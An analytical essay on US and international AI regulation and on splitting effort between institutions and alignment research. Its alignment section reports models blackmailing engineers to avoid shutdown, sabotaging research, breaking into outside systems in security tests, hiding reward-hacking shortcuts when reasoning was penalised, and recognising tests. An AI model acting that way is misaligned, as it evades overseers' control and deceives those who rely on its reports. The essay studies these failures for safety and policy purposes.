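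IFP found the most evidence for the first claim. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and in a simple forecast, METR projects that AI will perform more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In one open-ended project on AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. IFP considers the dangers plausible but hard to measure, and thinks the value of pacing depends on how governments do it.

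In its own version, officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations. They include a data centre built to demonstrate verification, guidelines drafted jointly with China, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government. Congress would also require companies to report how they manage the risks of automated research, and would protect whistleblowers.

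This is a sensible programme for a government that isn't yet sure how serious the danger is, since much of it would be useful anyway. But it would leave officials little power to stop a company that crossed the threshold and refused to change course. Congress might then have to write that power into law during the emergency.

### Amodei's plan for a law

Amodei wants Congress to act sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that governments and industry control the pace of AI together, and that the United States coordinate with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Its five elements, as Parekh and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*,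 describe them, are:

1. **Risk assessments** each time a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents.
2. **Mandatory testing** by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but would have to follow a defined procedure.
3. **Evaluators inside each company**, with roughly the access of an employee. The model is bank supervision.
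4. **A waiting period** before a significantly more capable model may help to build future ones.
5. **Capability thresholds** that a company may not cross without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei suggests that the waiting period last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself, during which a new model can do safety and security work but not research that would make future models more capable. The wait is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design, train and test their successors without people.

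If each model has to help build the next one, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, even if building a model takes no time. A 60-day wait allows about six, and a 14-day wait allows 26. A fixed wait therefore has the most effect when AI research is moving fastest, whereas a fixed compute threshold becomes weaker as algorithms improve.

Much depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable, because a company might make many small improvements, each too small to start the waiting period. A California bill introduced on 8 December, SB 27, would close this gap by counting the waiting period from the developer's last change to the model's weights. Until the period ended, the developer could sell the model and use it for safety work but not for frontier AI research. The bill would also cap the share of computing power used for such research.

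Starting in April 2027, both rules would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

Under either version, evaluators with access to internal records could see whether a new model was running research experiments. They would find it harder to tell whether an experiment was safety research, which the rules permit, because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

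Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but the prospects for regulation are still uncertain. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects Trump to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

### The charge of regulatory capture

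Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report. The term means that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that only established companies can afford to follow. Karpf (2026) shares this suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but observing that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

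The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that a self-interested proposal can still solve a real problem. Sacks would let each company choose whether to slow down, but the careful ones would then fall behind. Amodei argues that one unsafe company could endanger the public even if most operate safely. His proposed law would exempt companies far from the frontier and let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which suggests that profit is not his only aim.

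Whether the waiting period helps the leading company depends on who has to wait. Anthropic's own rule applies only to a model that advances the frontier. If a law copied this rule, the leader would have to wait while its competitors used their new models immediately, so they could catch up. If the law made every large developer wait, as SB 27 would, the companies might stay in roughly their present order, which would benefit the leader.

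The charge is more convincing when it is about who writes the details of regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies know more than officials about how to test their models, so they could shape the tests even after failing to get the law they wanted.

### What OpenAI's blueprint left unspecified

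OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, examined each provision and asked what it would take to make it work:

| Provision | What OpenAI proposed | What the law would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk evaluations** | Companies test for severe risks | What "severe" means, and how to measure loss of control |
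| **Transparency reports** | Companies publish them but may remove trade secrets | Who decides whether a removal is justified |
| **Annual audits** | Companies hire independent auditors | Where to find qualified auditors, and how to keep them independent of the client |
| **Incident reports** | Companies report "critical safety incidents" | Which incidents count, the deadline and who receives the report |
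| **Liability** | No blanket exemption for severe harm | The standard of care, and who may sue |
| **State laws** | Federal law replaces state rules on the same risks | Which risks are "the same", and when the replacement happens |

Definitions of this kind can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled how to define the incidents companies must report.

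OpenAI's main provision would require CAISI to test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty, so models would be more likely to be released before testing was finished when CAISI was busy. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead. She also thinks government staff might do the testing faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

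If Congress cancelled state laws before CAISI had working tests, companies would temporarily be under neither state nor federal rules. California's law on frontier AI is already in force and has its own penalties. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that a single federal law should override state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Congress could partly meet both demands by replacing each state rule only once its federal equivalent was working.

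Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Two leading companies therefore disagree about the most important power a regulator could have, so Congress has no single industry position to adopt.

### Money, secrets and published models

Any of these laws would cost the companies money. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. That is about 300 times the annual funding for CAISI implied by a draft House bill, which Khan puts at roughly $100 million.

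Investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the 14-day wait, according to Parekh, though one morning's trading is poor evidence of how investors would react to a long pause. Anthropic's founders also have enough votes to resist ordinary shareholders, but managers at other companies may not.

The race with China gives companies that oppose regulation an effective argument. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on frontier models in May because he feared it would endanger the American lead. The order he signed in June relied on voluntary cooperation. Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, a ban on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and better protection against theft. These measures might preserve the lead during a slowdown, but they would make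 an agreement with China harder to reach.

Trade secrets are easier to deal with. An evaluator with an employee's access could learn methods worth billions of dollars to a competitor, but bank supervisors also handle sensitive information, and American law already makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Congress could extend the same duty to private evaluators and bar them from joining a competing company for some years. Khan proposes that companies file a complete, confidential copy of each safety report with the regulator, who could check what the companies had removed from the public version. Plan A would go much further and publish the research itself.

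A company might also threaten to leave the country. It can change its legal address quickly, but a large data centre takes years to build and needs chips that few countries can supply. A law could cover every company that trains or sells frontier models in the United States, wherever it is registered. To stop a company from training in a country with weaker rules and selling elsewhere, governments would also need conditions on chip exports, like those in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.

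Openly released models are the hardest to control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator can't recall the copies, even by revoking the licence, and Khan notes that the developer can no longer see how people misuse them. Any compulsory test must therefore come before publication, and American law can't impose one on a developer in China that has no business in the United States. Published models could also weaken a waiting period. A company that had to keep its newest model out of AI research could use a rival's published model instead, if that was better than its own previous one.

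## Dividing effort between institutions and alignment research

A waiting period or a treaty can give researchers more time, but that time helps only if they know how to use it. The case for putting money and talent into institutions therefore depends partly on how far alignment research has come.

### Alignment research at the end of 2026

Training now removes many known kinds of bad behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas and found that they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The results below are averaged over three tests, which cover blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A *token* is a word or part of one.

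| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI's ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice conversations are the most encouraging result because the training carried over to a quite different situation. In the conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks, whereas in the tests the AI acts by itself. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved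 AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests carried over less well. It improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, so it could conceal a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly this way, almost never used blackmail in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Its scores are also hard to interpret. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment but had become much better at recognising tests.

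In December, Lindsey (2026), who works on the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May. Researchers can find training that carries over to new situations, but they can't reliably predict which training will. They therefore have to test each method, and they can test only the situations that somebody has thought of.

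Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a second line of defence, but it is becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Careless training can make monitoring even less useful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's answers rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the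 signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

This was a small experiment, not a model that Google sold. But in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google now avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

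In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a contractor's mistake gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

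Informed people disagree about how worrying the risks from AI are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger says he thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. He would find it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average person, but he is still very worried about future models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in July that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

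The evidence supports both Hubinger's approval of current models and his worry about later ones. Developers can fix a fault once they can measure it, but nobody has shown that the fixes will hold in systems more capable than the people checking them. The remaining work is also hard to measure. Cheng noticed in the autumn that Anthropic's public roadmap of its main safety goals contained no goal for alignment. A government that wanted to end a pause once alignment was "solved" would have no agreed test to write into the law.

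### The case for starting institutions early

Past treaties and the forecasts for secure chip meters suggest that institutions take a long time to build. Suppose researchers solve alignment in 2030, and governments wait until then to start work on an institution that takes six years to build. Until 2036, whoever owns the most capable AI would have a reliable instrument of power and few outside limits on using it.

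This is a good reason to start early, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend. A builder orders the part with the longest delivery time first, even if it is cheap. Similarly, governments could begin recording new chips and drafting inspection rules now while most of the money still went to alignment.

Institutions could also give researchers more time. In its work on blackmail by AI models, Anthropic went from discovering the problem to having several effective remedies in about a year, which suggests how much research can achieve in that time. AI systems may now make each month of research more productive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and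 tried it on a smaller model for about half an hour on a single chip.

The agents' best methods greatly reduced the faults and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

If this continues, researchers could do far more in a pause of a few months than they did in the same time in 2024, provided the rules let them keep using capable models. But Chen and colleagues chose faults for which a public benchmark can measure success. They distinguish these from tasks that are hard for people to supervise, where flawed human judgement could miss an AI researcher's mistakes. Most of the danger from superintelligence lies in such tasks, so it is unclear how much a pause would speed up the most important research.

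A third reason to start early is that companies and governments are more likely to accept limits on the winner of the race while they don't know who will win. The American lead weakens this argument, but even if the United States is confident of winning, it can't be sure which of its companies or future presidents would control the system.

Better alignment research may also make it more important who writes the rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their model specification before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. A specification that shapes a model this deeply gives its writers more power, and today the companies that own the models write the specifications.

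### The case for alignment first

People who favour concentrating on alignment worry that lawmakers don't yet understand what they would be regulating. The experiments above show how a sensible rule could go wrong. A regulator in 2025 might have ordered developers to penalise any sign of cheating in a model's reasoning, which Google's experiment suggests would have made silent cheating more common. A law requiring a near-zero score on a blackmail test would have encouraged companies to train on that test, but such training improved the score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

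These examples are a stronger argument against fixed technical rules than against institutions. A law could instead establish an agency, give it access to models and let it revise its tests every few months, so that only the agency's powers would be hard to change. But judging whether the tests are any good requires many of the same experts who would otherwise work on alignment.

An early institution could also use up political support. If governments paused AI development before the danger was obvious and nothing bad happened, voters might conclude that the warnings had been false. Companies would have lost money, and a second pause might be harder to win when one was needed. Small measures carry much less of this risk. Few voters would resent a chip registry or a rule requiring companies to report incidents, and both would make a later pause easier to enforce.

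Capable, aligned AI might also make institutions much easier to build. It could help negotiators, find weaknesses in monitoring devices, and analyse inspection records without revealing them. On this view, people who spend the next few years on verification may be doing work that AI will soon do faster.

How much AI could help depends on the task. If an AI reports a flaw in a monitoring device, engineers can easily check it by trying the attack themselves. Advice about whether a treaty is fair is much harder to check, and a government would have good reason to suspect advice from a system that its rival had trained. Waiting for better AI also has a disadvantage, because the best negotiating tools would arrive just when the country or company that owned them had the least need to negotiate.

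### A model with two risks

Simple arithmetic helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Let *m* be the chance that the most powerful AI is misaligned, with disastrous results. Let *u* be the chance that, if it is aligned, the people in charge use it disastrously. The total risk is:

*m* + (1 − *m*)*u*

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of misalignment, *m*, is 60% and the chance of misuse, *u*, is 20%. The total risk is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68%. Halving the chance of misalignment lowers the total to 44%, while halving the chance of misuse lowers it only to 64%. An institution that halved the chance of misuse and also gave researchers enough time to cut the chance of misalignment from 60% to 45% would lower the total to about 51%.

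The order changes with the inputs. In the table, the institution always halves misuse and cuts misalignment by a quarter:

| Chance of misalignment | Chance of misuse if aligned | No action | Halve misalignment | Halve misuse | Institution that does both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 92% | 56% | 91% | 71% |
| 60% | 20% | 68% | 44% | 64% | 51% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 28% | 28% | 24% |
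| 10% | 40% | 46% | 43% | 28% | 26% |

Halving the larger probability always helps more than halving the smaller one. Someone who thinks misalignment is very likely should usually favour alignment research, while someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy should worry about who will control AI. Much of the dispute about priorities may come from this difference in expectations.

In the original case, the institution would do as much good as halving misalignment if the delay it created cut misalignment to about 38%. An institution that created no delay would do much less good. So if misalignment is the main danger, the best reason to build institutions is to slow development, and a body that only decided who may direct the AI would address the smaller part of the risk.

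A donor can choose where to send the next million dollars but can't choose to halve a risk, so it is more useful to compare small reductions. In the original case, reducing misalignment by 1% of its present value lowers the total risk six times as much as reducing misuse by 1%. Work against misuse would therefore be the better choice only if each dollar achieved more than six times the proportional reduction. If both probabilities were 20%, the two reductions would lower the total risk equally. With a 10% chance of misalignment and a 40% chance of misuse, reducing misuse would lower it six times as much.

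Progress on either problem also makes work on the other more valuable. When misalignment is 60% likely, an institutional reform that halves misuse removes 4 percentage points of risk. If researchers bring the likelihood of misalignment down to 30%, the same reform removes 7 points, so good news about alignment is a reason to put more effort into institutions.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, an institution either works or does nothing, but a failed one could make matters worse. For example, an agreement might collapse and leave a compute overhang. Suppose a collapse raised the chance of misalignment to 70% and left misuse at 20%, for a total risk of 76%. If half of all agreements collapsed, which is close to AI Futures Project's estimate for the first ten years, the average risk would be about 63%, only slightly better than 68%. If a collapse instead raised misalignment to 90%,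 the average would be about 71%, and the world would have done better without the agreement.

The two probabilities may also be connected. A shared project that concentrates power could make misuse more likely even as it gives researchers more time. An alignment method that makes AI follow orders more faithfully helps a tyrant as well as a democratic government. Some safety research also makes models more useful, which can speed up the race.

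The model treats all disasters as equally bad, although many people would consider extinction worse than a dictatorship that might one day fall. It leaves out wars over data centres, attacks by outsiders who steal a model, and the medical and economic benefits that would be lost through delay. The inputs are invented, and serious people would choose very different ones. They can use the model to see which of their beliefs matter most to the choice, but not to find out which beliefs are right.

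### One person's odds for a ten-year slowdown

One co-author of *AI 2040* has published rough odds of what they call a great future:

| Course of action | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A ten-year slowdown, run well and on the lines of Plan A | 95% |
| A ten-year slowdown that only imposes strict limits on compute | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The cruder slowdown also limits safety research, because officials can't tell it apart from research that makes AI more capable. The co-author therefore expects a larger gain from running a slowdown well (45 percentage points) than from having a crude one at all (30 points). If that is right, the most valuable additions to an institution may be technical staff who can judge whether an experiment is safety research.

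These figures are one person's judgement, not calculations, and the 95% applies only if events follow the path in the story. The same co-author puts the chance of a hidden project overtaking the deal at around 20%, and accepts the 50% estimate for a breakdown or serious decline. If those two dangers were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be 40%. If every other case turned out as badly as having no slowdown, the chance of a great future would be 50% (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20%). That is still well above the 20% without a slowdown, but it makes an attempted Plan A look about as good as the co-author's crude slowdown.

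### Staff and money

The best recent count of people is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which covers organisations that describe their work as AI safety:

| | Technical research | Policy, governance and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Full-time staff, 2025** | About 600 | About 500 |
| **Organisations** | 68 | 49 |
| **Yearly growth in staff** | 21% | 30% |

If both growth rates continued, the two groups would be the same size by early 2028. But the count is incomplete. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online summary that gives the technical figures, cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that several thousand people work on major AI risks, counting staff at the leading companies and universities. Most of the missing researchers are probably technical, so the gap between the fields may be wider than the table shows.

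The 500 people on the policy side also do many different jobs. They include lobbyists for state laws, campaigners and people who write about export controls, so the number working on treaties, verification or constitutional limits must be far smaller. The total doesn't include diplomats and officials, who would do much of the work if governments decided to build an institution.

Both fields may be growing more slowly than AI development. One reader of the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* guessed that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30–40% a year. If it grew by 35% and the number of technical safety staff grew by 21%, the ratio of safety staff to them would fall by about 10% a year.

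Researchers' interests have changed as well. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field, classifies 67% of events in 2005–2013 as foundations and strategy, but only 6% of those in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60%, and Anthropic became the best-connected organisation. The direction of the change is clear, although events are a crude measure and big laboratories announce results more often than treaty lawyers do.

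Current spending is harder to establish. Coefficient Giving, a large donor formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave away around $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, but hasn't published a total for AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* puts the donor's recorded grants for technical AI safety in 2024 at $28 million, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. IFP wants CAISI's yearly budget to be three times the full $28 million. If Congress agreed, private donors would no longer largely determine what happens in testing, and could look for work that governments neglect.

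The source of funding matters more for building institutions than for alignment research. Someone who owns shares in an AI company may want that company to make safer models, but a treaty or a licensing law could reduce the value of those shares. Manifund, a funding platform, reports that Coefficient Giving passes some equity to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its own AI policy grants independent of the companies those policies would affect. Some of the money that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away may go to AI safety, and groups that want binding rules on Anthropic would have to consider whether they could accept it.

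Surveys offer little guidance on how to divide effort between the two fields. For the largest one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better. Grace and colleagues didn't ask them to choose between alignment research and institutions, and the survey predates most of the evidence above. A new survey could ask AI researchers, diplomats and arms-control inspectors how they would divide a fixed budget, and which result would change their answer.

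### Work that serves both

Some projects serve both institutions and alignment research, which reduces the need to choose between them. Evaluations, for example, help researchers find faults, and regulators and companies need them to decide what to stop. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra depended on alignment tests. But evaluations already received most of the recorded technical grants in 2024, and a test is much less useful if the model can recognise it. Additional money may do more good if it funds ways to detect when a model recognises a test, rather than more test questions.

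Tools that examine a model's internal activity could serve both alignment research and institutions because they don't rely on what the model writes. Lindsey's team now gives more attention to catching misbehaviour as it happens and investigating its causes. An inspector could use such tools to look for a secret loyalty to a company or a president. The tools would then need to work even when the developer is uncooperative, which is a harder standard than researchers normally set.

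Work on verification hardware mostly serves institutions, but it could help alignment too. A secure way to prove which model passed a safety test would let outside researchers rely on a company's results without seeing its weights. Few engineers work on such devices, and the work needn't wait for a treaty. Verification is therefore a good choice for someone unsure whether alignment or institutions matter more.

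An alignment method can depend on an institution. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, for example, requires reasoning that people can read, but competition may push companies towards neuralese, where models reason in internal vectors instead of text. An agreement could forbid developers to penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, and let auditors inspect the training code. This would preserve monitoring while researchers looked for something better. The rule should have an expiry date, since a future model's written reasoning might no longer reflect how it makes decisions.

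### Choosing where to work or give

A person's skills should often count for more than general estimates of which field is more valuable. Even if alignment research were six times as valuable, someone who would be an average machine-learning researcher but an excellent treaty lawyer might still do more good by practising law. Alignment research needs people who can design experiments and notice when a result looks good for the wrong reasons. Institutions need hardware security engineers, inspectors, lawyers and negotiators, and particularly people who understand both model training and government.

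The results of Chen and colleagues also matter for career choices. If AI agents can already beat experienced researchers at reducing well-understood faults, another person doing that work adds less than before. People might contribute more by finding faults that no benchmark measures, checking the agents' work or building institutions, and donors could pay for the agents' computing power.

Several kinds of evidence should lead people to change their minds:

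| New evidence | Where to put more effort |
|---|---|
| Alignment training keeps working in audits that its designers couldn't see, over several generations of models | Institutions, because misuse becomes a larger part of the remaining risk |
| Silent misbehaviour increases, or models recognise most tests | Alignment research, and rules that protect monitoring |
| AI agents succeed at alignment research that people find hard to check, and later events confirm their results | Computing power for the agents, and people for institutions |
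| Independent teams fail to break a verification device | Institutions, because an agreement becomes more practical |
| China and the United States open negotiations on training limits | Institutions at once, since the opportunity may be short |
| Talks collapse and neither government wants to resume them | Alignment research, domestic law and cheap preparations such as chip records |

A funder could prepare for these changes by making some grants for only a year and keeping a reserve. Work on chip records and relationships with foreign officials needs longer grants, because a gap of even a year is hard to repair. Someone early in a career can test their fit in less time, for instance by spending three months trying to reproduce an alignment result and three months helping to attack a monitoring prototype.
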